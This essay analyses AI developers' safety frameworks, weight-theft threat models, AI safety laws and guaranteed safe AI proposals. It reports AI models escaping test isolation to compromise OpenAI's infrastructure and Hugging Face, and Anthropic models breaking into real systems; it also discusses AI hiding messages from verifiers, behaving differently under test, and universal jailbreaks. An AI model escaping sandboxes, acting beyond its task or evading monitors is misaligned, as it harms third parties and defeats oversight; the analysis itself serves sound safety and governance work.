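### Who might steal a model

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Companies therefore have to decide which thieves to plan for, much as the NRC did with its design basis threat.

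They borrow their vocabulary from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they can bring to an operation:

1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for an easy target
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations
5. the most capable states in their top-priority operations

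Five security levels correspond to these classes, so a company at security level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop most syndicates but not a determined intelligence agency. The table compares the three companies' plans.

| | Model that helps people with modest resources make biological or chemical weapons | Model that can automate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "ASL-3" security, which since 2025 has not had to stop sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Promises research into stronger security, but no level; recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry |
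| Google DeepMind | SL2, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Recommends SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI (2025) | Controls against "external and internal adversaries", with no class named | Halt until OpenAI has specified the controls |

Google DeepMind gives the clearest reasons. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it as a syndicate could. That is probably true, but if a syndicate stole the weights and published them, anyone could download them, and the company acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging. For models that help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the weights, but judges that higher security would probably hinder innovation too much to be justified, partly because automated defences could limit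 the damage. The NRC commissioners made a similar judgement about how much protection was justified when they dropped two weapons that terrorists were known to have, but they did not publish their reasoning, as Google DeepMind did.

The company can also accept a lower level than it recommends, for example if its security matches what others apply to similar models. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the report's specific measures. This leaves engineers free to find better defences, but an outsider cannot use a checklist to tell whether a system has reached SL3.

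OpenAI's framework cites general security standards and describes its controls in some detail, but does not specify how capable an attacker those controls should withstand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, asks the company to discuss, as Anthropic does, which attackers it does and does not plan to stop. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a theft by a foreign intelligence agency would mean the security had failed or was never meant to stop such an agency. The NRC's argument for secrecy is weaker in this case, because an intelligence agency gains little from learning that a company plans only for criminals.

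Attackers can also gain a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. A later RAND report applies the five classes to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy, narrowing the insider threats that its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an unusually skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision on its policy updates page.

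The changelog in Anthropic's policy gives two main reasons. The standard addresses a catastrophe in which many people use an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought so few employees could steal the weights that they did not significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, the danger was mostly sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

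The comparison with jailbreaks is sensible, except that a company can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall published weights. The risk of theft can also be substantial even if few employees are capable of it. If 50 people could steal the weights, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would is about 5 per cent. Anthropic may have had good evidence that the real figure is far lower, but the changelog includes no estimate.

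By contrast, Anthropic now recommends that AI companies whose models can automate AI research have safeguards against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic treats this as an aim and does not promise to meet it alone.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Besides listing safeguards, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

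In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

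Suppose, as a rough illustration, that five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total annual risk of about 9.6 per cent. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 7.8 per cent. The pause increases the total, as this argument requires, only if it raises each remaining company's risk above about 2.5 per cent, for example because the others have lost a competitor that pushed them to be careful. That is possible, but it is a claim about how rivals behave, and Anthropic has an interest in believing it.

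Critics also object to the broken promise itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside the company, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake, though he was not at Anthropic when it made them. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants disagree about how firm the promise was. One quotes an earlier explanation of such commitments, which provided for delay "if needed", and finds it strange to read those words as an exception for competition. But the same explanation discussed escape clauses and relied largely on influencing public policy. The critics have a strong point about timing, since Anthropic expected to be able to keep the promise when it made it, then dropped it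 when competition made a costly pause more likely.

Anthropic replaced the pause with narrower commitments. For example, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions apply. It also says it can still pause in other cases.

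The other two companies' safeguards also depend partly on what rivals do. Google DeepMind considers its recommended security levels effective only if the entire field applies them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor.

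OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold was tested in 2026. Its 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI was therefore still working out its rules for Critical models when it already had one it wanted to release.

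Company executives have the final say on most of these decisions. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board must approve changes to the policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of that company's framework, finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

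### Tests that were not isolated

Companies measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack practice targets. They reduce its safeguards for these tests, because refusals would hide much of what it can do. Everyone else's safety then depends on the assumption that the model cannot reach real systems.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists this kind of isolation among the claims that can support a safety argument, and recommends testing it. It also warns that a model able to get around such barriers could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during an internal cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that nobody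 had instructed them to target.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes tests in which the company's models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

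In Anthropic's case, the assumption was false before the test began. Testers might have discovered this simply by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test network before starting the model. That check would not have been enough for OpenAI, where the models got past the controls in place. In either case, a proof that a model is harmless on an isolated network would have given no assurance. To rely on such a proof, engineers would have to show that the isolation holds against the model itself, and keep monitoring for connections that should not exist.

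On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### What the law fixes

Legislators have built on the companies' frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. These laws make the voluntary frameworks mandatory, but let developers set most of the thresholds.

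| Law | What the state sets | What the developer sets | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Which models it covers and the broad kinds of risk | Risk tiers and the case that remaining risk is acceptable | The developer assesses its own framework; the European Commission supervises |
| California's SB 53 | Which models it covers and what counts as catastrophic | Capability thresholds and safeguards | No annual independent audit |
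| New York's RAISE Act | Which developers it covers | Capability thresholds and safeguards | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Which developers it covers | Capability thresholds and safeguards | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with the European and Californian rules, shows how this division works. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework's upper two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks nevertheless repeat, almost word for word, the High and Critical capability thresholds that OpenAI set in the older one, even though helping someone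 kill 50 people presumably takes a less capable model than helping them kill thousands.

The European rules require OpenAI to document, for each model, why it considers the risk acceptable and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Most of the earlier cases lacked such a requirement. If something materially undermines the justification, the company has to reassess the risk and update its report to the regulator as appropriate. A developer that relied on an isolated network would therefore have a reason to write down what would happen if the isolation failed.

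The American laws rely more on publication and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises their main duties. California has required companies to publish frameworks since January 2026 and gives them 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report one. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to influence a decision about a major model, but a public finding that the company had broken its own rules might.

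Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors may question a threat model or only check that the company followed it. Anthropic already provides for both kinds of review. For the second, an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. That check would have given a reviewer no reason to object to the 2025 footnote on insiders, because a company can follow its policy without defending against an attacker the policy excludes.

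In Anthropic's other, more demanding kind of review, experts without a financial interest in the company read a nearly complete version of its risk report and publish their disagreements with its reasoning. Anthropic has to arrange this only if either a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it.

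## Guaranteed safe AI and its world models, from 2024

The AI companies' frameworks describe dangers and safeguards, but they contain no proof that the safeguards work. In 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues proposed that powerful AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that developers should supply quantitative guarantees. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A proof can cover untested cases, but it applies only within a description of the world that someone has to write.

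### Three components and a permissible set

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. The AI system may remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

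In the formal definition, the policy *π* is the system's rule for choosing actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification *ψ* gives the policy and the world model a score *ψ*(*π*, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability, across all those distributions, that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates the score, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set".

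The permissible set therefore implicitly determines the acceptable level of risk. The set might contain only scores above 0.999999, but the mathematics would work equally well with a threshold of 0.5. The definition in the main text also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table lists their six levels for world models and adds who could examine the assumptions at each level.

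| Level | World model | Who could examine its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody directly, because they are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Nobody directly, though testers can compare its predictions with events |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | Testers, who check whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
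| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated | Experts in the field, who audit them fully |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Anyone able to check the proof and the physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody needs to, because there are none about the world |

Specifications have eight levels. At level 1, people judge the system by intuition. At level 3, engineers write formal rules for a few limited properties, and at level 7 the specification encodes everything people might want in any situation. Verifiers have eleven levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Level 8, for example, requires a formula for the share of possible cases the verifier has not yet covered.

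The levels for world models rank how well people can understand an assumption, regardless of how independent those people are, so an expert paid by the developer can complete a level 3 audit. A system can also combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of society. The least rigorous model would then cover human behaviour, which carmakers and regulators found hardest to agree on.

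### Drivers, attackers and delays

People are too complex for a model of them to be both accurate and easy to understand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model need not predict what they will do. It can instead contain a set *H* of permitted human behaviours. The verifier then has to establish a condition such as

Pr(harm | *π*, *h*) ≤ *p* for every *h* in *H*

where *p* is the acceptable risk. Nobody has to estimate how likely each behaviour is. Mobileye's rules treat the car in front in the same way, allowing it any braking up to *b_max*.

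A guarantee with a low *p* can still be weak if *H* is small. Suppose one carmaker proves a risk of at most one in a million per encounter with pedestrians who move at up to 1.5 metres per second, and its rival proves one in ten thousand for pedestrians who move at up to 4.6 metres per second. If one pedestrian in a hundred moves at a speed between these limits, the first carmaker's guarantee doesn't cover 1 per cent of encounters, a share that is a hundred times the risk its rival allows.

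For automated driving, Dalrymple and colleagues would use a ranked set of rules as the specification, like the Rulebook that IEEE's working group considered in 2020. The world model would consist of traffic scenarios, with models of the car's parts, other road users, the road and the weather. The developer can measure the delay in the car's sensors and brakes, which belongs to the model of the car's parts. But another driver's reaction time is part of that driver's behaviour, so somebody has to choose it as a limit on *H*. Outside these scenarios, a backup system would follow a smaller set of essential rules that rely on weaker assumptions.

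In one example, an AI system translates a program from C, in which programmers manage memory themselves, into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to contain none of the listed kinds of security flaw. The world model states which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose the C program copies a user's name into 64 bytes of memory without checking its length. A 100-byte name overwrites the memory that follows. The translation should remove this kind of flaw, so the Rust program must do something else with long names. It could stop, reject the name or cut it to 64 bytes. If the world model assumes that names never exceed 64 bytes, all three versions are provably correct. But if the program cuts long names, two people whose names start with the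 same 64 bytes may share an account. Someone has to decide what should happen to a long name, because the old code doesn't specify it.

The AI system may itself be the attacker, for example by hiding a message in its answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Twenty such responses could still distinguish more than a million messages. A commenter reads the proposal as assuming that people stay safe if they receive fewer than *N* adversarial bits, and adds that nobody knows a good value for *N*.

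An earlier outline, Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), also leaves human behaviour largely unspecified, partly to remove incentives for an AI system to interfere with people. A reply beneath it warns that someone could substitute a detailed model of how people respond to language, and that the resulting plans would probably include attempts to persuade them. Restricting who may revise a world model is therefore itself a safety measure.

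### An error rate of one in a thousand

Dalrymple and colleagues' error formula gives a provably safe system a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ of staying safe for *n* steps, where *ε* is the world model's maximum error rate per step. With *ε* = 0.001, this lower limit falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, which a car that recalculates ten times a second completes in less than two minutes. Keeping the limit at 99 per cent for an hour in the same car would require *ε* to be below about one in 3.6 million. The car's actual probability of staying safe may be much higher than the limit, because a wrong prediction does not necessarily hurt anyone.

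The formula requires *ε* to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far, so an average error rate is not enough. Suppose a model makes exactly one mistake in every 1,000 steps, at a random step. Its error rate is 0.001 at each step, but every run of 1,000 steps contains an error, so the lower limit is zero rather than 37 per cent.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example and do not say who should estimate *ε*. A developer with good measurements could justify a value for a machine in steady surroundings. Justifying a value is much harder when errors are rare. Mobileye's researchers wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving. Guaranteeing this with the formula at ten steps a second would require an *ε* of about three in 100 trillion. Someone relying on observation alone would need about three billion error-free hours to be 95 per cent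 confident that *ε* was that low, as long as it would take to demonstrate the target without any proof.

The proof does save some work. Test driving has to start again when the developer changes the planning software, but a record of how hard other drivers brake remains useful as long as those drivers don't change their behaviour. Any car with suitable sensors can add to the record.

A capable planner can make an accurate model less reliable, though. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the risks of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that makes it look better than every sound plan. The planner will then choose a faulty plan about 63 per cent of the time, and the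 verifier will approve it because it relies on the same world model. Experts who measure the model's error rate on ordinary actions could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the actions an AI system selects.

Past frequencies are even less useful for predicting deliberate attacks, because an attacker can wait until the model is wrong. The NRC's analysts had the same difficulty estimating how many people might attack a reactor.

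### Who would deliberate

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend setting acceptable risk through collective deliberation. This could produce a *societal risk curve*, which limits how often harmful events of each size may happen. For instance, the curve might allow an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years and one that kills a thousand people once in a million years.

Their later discussion explains that guarantees would make democratic oversight easier because outsiders could examine a written specification, and regulators and the public could challenge the assumptions behind a proof. But it does not say who would deliberate, how they would settle disagreements or who would turn their conclusions into mathematics. In their account, the public would ideally help choose the acceptable risk from the start, but could challenge the world model only after someone else had written it.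 The world model would include an assumed limit on how fast pedestrians run, even though that limit determines which pedestrians the guarantee protects.

Dalrymple's outline contains a more specific idea. It would accept different world models and specifications from all stakeholders and look for a *Nash bargaining solution*, the plan that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u_k* − *d_k*)

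Here *u_i* is the value of the plan to stakeholder *i*. The baseline *d_i* is the value stakeholder *i* could expect if one of the *k* stakeholders, chosen at random, decided everything alone. The plan must leave everyone at least as well off as this lottery would.

A commenter objects that the baseline lottery rewards malice. If a small group would use its turn to torture everyone else, the others will accept terrible terms to avoid the lottery. Bargaining over world models is also an odd way to settle facts. If a carmaker's model contains no running pedestrians, a plan that endangers them looks good to the carmaker, and the bargain gives weight to an error that could be corrected by watching traffic for a day.

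### Proofs from the laws of physics

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed basing AI safety on mathematical proof and physical laws, which nobody has to negotiate. In their plan, AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. A global standard would then require powerful hardware to run only this code, and the hardware would come with its own proof that nobody can make it run anything else. They argue that an AI system could not do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it became.

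They support the plan with Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI system may find it. This inference holds for a computer if the axioms describe it completely. In the wider world, a missing proof shows only that the property fails in some situation the axioms allow, and that situation may never occur. For example, nobody can prove that a car keeps a safe distance if the axioms put no limit on how hard the car in front can brake. A limit of 13 metres per second squared would make a proof possible. It exceeds the braking rate of every car on Weast's list, but it is an assumption about cars rather than a law of physics.

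The hardware also needs a threat model. Tegmark and Omohundro call for precise models of what an adversary can do, and for designs that are provably safe against "specified levels of attack". Someone has to specify those levels, as the NRC did for reactors. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they want devices to erase their secret keys when they detect tampering.

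A system can meet a simple specification and still be insecure. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for fifteen years the code that protected US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been true throughout, even though the code was easy to guess.

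They would have humans write the specifications, with help from AI. Safety standards would be "agreed upon by society", much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator, but the hardware would enforce them automatically. A higher-level rule, also built into hardware, could set a voting procedure for changing the standards. This answers the question of who can revise an assumption more directly than most of the earlier cases do, though it leaves open who gets a vote.

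Automatic enforcement also applies mistakes without exception. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a plane that blocks any attempt to fly it into a building. Such a plane would have to overrule its pilots based on its sensor readings, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this danger and list provably valid sensors among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Dickson's objections

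Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can model the world well enough for such guarantees. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

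The critique goes on to more ambitious guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus. In 2022 researchers set a record by simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data for simulating a body are also missing. When researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

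Part of this criticism depends on what the advocates promise. Dickson describes them as seeking a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 framework aims for a quantified risk, and that its specifications may include probabilities of harm. This correction is fair for the framework, but it applies less well to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about what an AI system provably cannot do.

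Ammann answers the point about simulation by arguing that a model can be sound without being exact. Biologists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. They could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus is harmless to people, whatever else is unknown about it. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells.

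The reply meets the objection for viruses that infect people, if the list of human proteins is complete and the model of each pair is reliable. It doesn't cover a bacterium that poisons people without entering their cells. It also leads to excess caution, like that of the car that slows down for everyone who might run into the road. A model that treats every outcome as possible is sound and easy to write, but it would rule out useful therapies. Writing a sound model that still permits some of them is difficult, and someone has to decide how many to give up.

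In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes the more general criticism that a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to ask directly what could go wrong and why. But the new problem can be easier, as when Koopman and colleagues replaced a bound on braking with the question of whether a car had correctly recognised a dry road, which engineers can test.

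### Explicit assumptions and runtime monitors

Defenders of the framework also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage over a system whose assumptions are buried in its training data. But people also have to examine the assumptions, and they examined the FAA's published four-second reaction time only after two crashes. A world model for a city or an electricity grid could contain thousands of such values. People may also trust a system with a proof more than one that has only passed tests, so a false assumption could do more damage.

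Dalrymple and colleagues add that a dangerous AI system would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument overlooks that an attacker needs to know of only one weakness, whereas a guarantee has to account for all of them. An AI system's knowledge might also take a form that no person could audit.

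Runtime monitors are a stronger reply, because they can detect a false assumption that nobody questioned beforehand. When events depart from the world model, the monitor switches control to a backup. Whether this prevents an accident depends on what the backup can still do. Suppose one car follows another at 30 metres per second, with the 70-metre gap given by Mobileye's formula. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and that the rear car brakes at 4. If the front car brakes at 10 instead, the rear car will hit it. But even if the monitor raises the alarm only after a full second of braking, the rear car can avoid the crash by braking at about 4.6. The same alarm would not help a lorry that can brake no harder than 4.

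Ammann describes a design that keeps such a reserve. A verifier checks, about two steps ahead, that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. If the next steps would make that impossible, the backup takes over before they happen. Each proof is then short and easier to find. The risk of a faulty model still accumulates over 1,000 steps, unless the monitor detects the fault while the backup can still act. For some AI systems there may be no such moment, because a backup cannot recall stolen data or a message that someone has already read.

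In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This goes too far, because a guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and a monitor checks whether they are met. The comment does expose a problem with the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests that the guarantee is unconditional.

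Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and acknowledges that the buyer would also have to trust the hardware. Dickson expects that trust to require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Such inspection is possible for a few data centres, but hardly for every laboratory machine.

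### Problems that need fewer assumptions

Some guarantees need only a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Omohundro takes the same approach to DNA in another comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes only those, so nobody would have to derive the effects of a virus from physics.

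This proposal is much easier to believe than a proof that a sequence is harmless. It also makes clear that the engineers must prove the machine obeys the list, while the board is responsible for the list's contents. The board would also have to consider whether someone could combine several approved fragments into a dangerous whole. But this proposal is narrower than the original. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of AI systems that would refuse to produce biochemical designs unless the designs were provably safe for humans, and the 2024 framework includes an AI system that judges whether the risk from a given sequence is low enough.

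Ammann accepts such limits. The approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grid control, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that they are necessary. The complaint is justified where the same project has to support both claims. Ammann's best answer is that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do, even if nobody could prove anything about the system itself.

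### When AI writes the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro divided making proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones, but by 2026 AI agents were doing both.

At least for software, making proofs easier to produce does seem to shift the difficulty to stating intentions and assumptions. The evidence comes from the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH module, which no specification covered, and the bottleneck that Lim and colleagues describe. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs first, and thought that major help with the rest would come only from a superintelligence, too late to be useful. Ammann expected that help sooner, from AI assistants that would suggest parts of a world model while human experts could still audit all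 of it.

When proofs are easy to produce, assumptions are also easier to revise. A regulator could ask for the same proof with the front car braking at 8, 10 and 12.57 metres per second squared and see how each choice would affect traffic. But a developer could run thousands of proofs to find the most convenient assumptions that still look reasonable, so the regulator would need to see the assumptions the developer tried and rejected as well as the final set.

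Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help people state what they want by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the C program, it could show the owner what each translation does with a 100-byte name, and the owner could choose the right result. Most people can do that more easily than they can write a formal rule. The method finds only differences between proposed specifications, so it would not have revealed the swapped fields unless one candidate had them in the right order.

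In another of their examples, AI infers the intended function of old software from its code, and stakeholders then help refine the specification. But code that contains a mistake is poor evidence of what was intended. A tool that inferred the purpose of MCAS from its software might specify reliance on a single sensor as intended behavior.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, would give AI a larger role. Existing methods of verification during learning rest on assumptions that "collapse" in open-ended settings, so Delgrange envisages agents that revise their world models and specifications as they work:

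1. A language model proposes a specification for an unfamiliar situation, based on human instructions or the agent's first observations.
2. It writes a program that serves as a world model.
3. A verifier checks the program against the specification and may return counterexamples.
4. The language model revises its work, the agent acts and collects new data, and the cycle starts again.

Delgrange's example is a warehouse robot that has to deliver a package without hitting workers. If something blocks a corridor, the language model changes the specification and the world model so the robot can find another route. This would be faster than the UN's process, which takes years to correct a number, but it would also let the AI system choose and revise both the form and the value of an assumption.

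A fixed rule against collisions would not be enough to make this safe. If the revised world model contained no workers in a corridor, the verifier would approve every route through that corridor as satisfying the rule. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification, which could favour world models with fewer obstacles. New observations should correct such a model, but perhaps only after the robot has encountered a worker there. The warehouse's owner could let the language model add workers, forklifts and obstacles freely, but require a person's approval before it removes any.

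## Attempts to let the public set AI safety specifications, 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, but they did not say who would deliberate or how. In October 2024 Dalrymple, as director of the British programme Safeguarded AI, offered researchers money to work this out. The £59 million programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would use a world model, a specification and proofs to keep other AI systems safe.

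ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. ARIA wanted ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. Such groups might avoid the imbalance in the census consultation, where every comment on the Bureau's list asked for better data. ARIA also wanted bargaining methods for people whose goals cannot be reconciled, tools for finding out what risks a society accepts, and rules to make AI developers account for the harm they might do to others. It planned to spend another £1 million later to study the programme's effects on society.

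ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded researchers lists six teams.

| Project | Led by |
|---|---|
| Deliberative AI specifications | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation |
| Aggregating safety preferences | Markus Brill, University of Warwick |
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI |
| Better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute |
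| Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations |
| Privacy-preserving safety verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, CISPA |

### A risk curve with three limits

Among other things, ARIA hoped to get a societal risk curve from the public. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation call this an F-N curve, where *F* is how often accidents kill at least *N* people.

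Suppose people agree on three limits for an AI system that runs a regional electricity grid. The system can cause three kinds of accident. One kills 2 people once in 50 years, another kills 20 once in 2,000 years, and the worst kills 200 once in 50,000 years. Each row of the table counts accidents of at least a given size.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit | Original system | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|---|
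| 1 or more | Once in 10 years | Once in 49 years | Once in 25 years |
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,900 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |

The original system breaks the last limit, although its worst accident accounts for only 7 per cent of the expected deaths. The redesign halves the frequency of the worst accident and doubles that of the smallest. It meets all three limits but raises expected deaths from about 5 to 9 per century.

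Whether the redesign is an improvement depends on how much worse people consider one accident that kills 200 than a hundred accidents that each kill 2. The steepness of the curve expresses this judgement. Here, accidents ten times as deadly have to be a hundred times as rare. If they had to be only ten times as rare, the last limit would be once in 1,000 years and the original system would pass. People also need to know what the limit covers. If a hundred regions each had a system that just met the last limit, the country could expect an accident that kills at least 100 people about once in 1,000 years.

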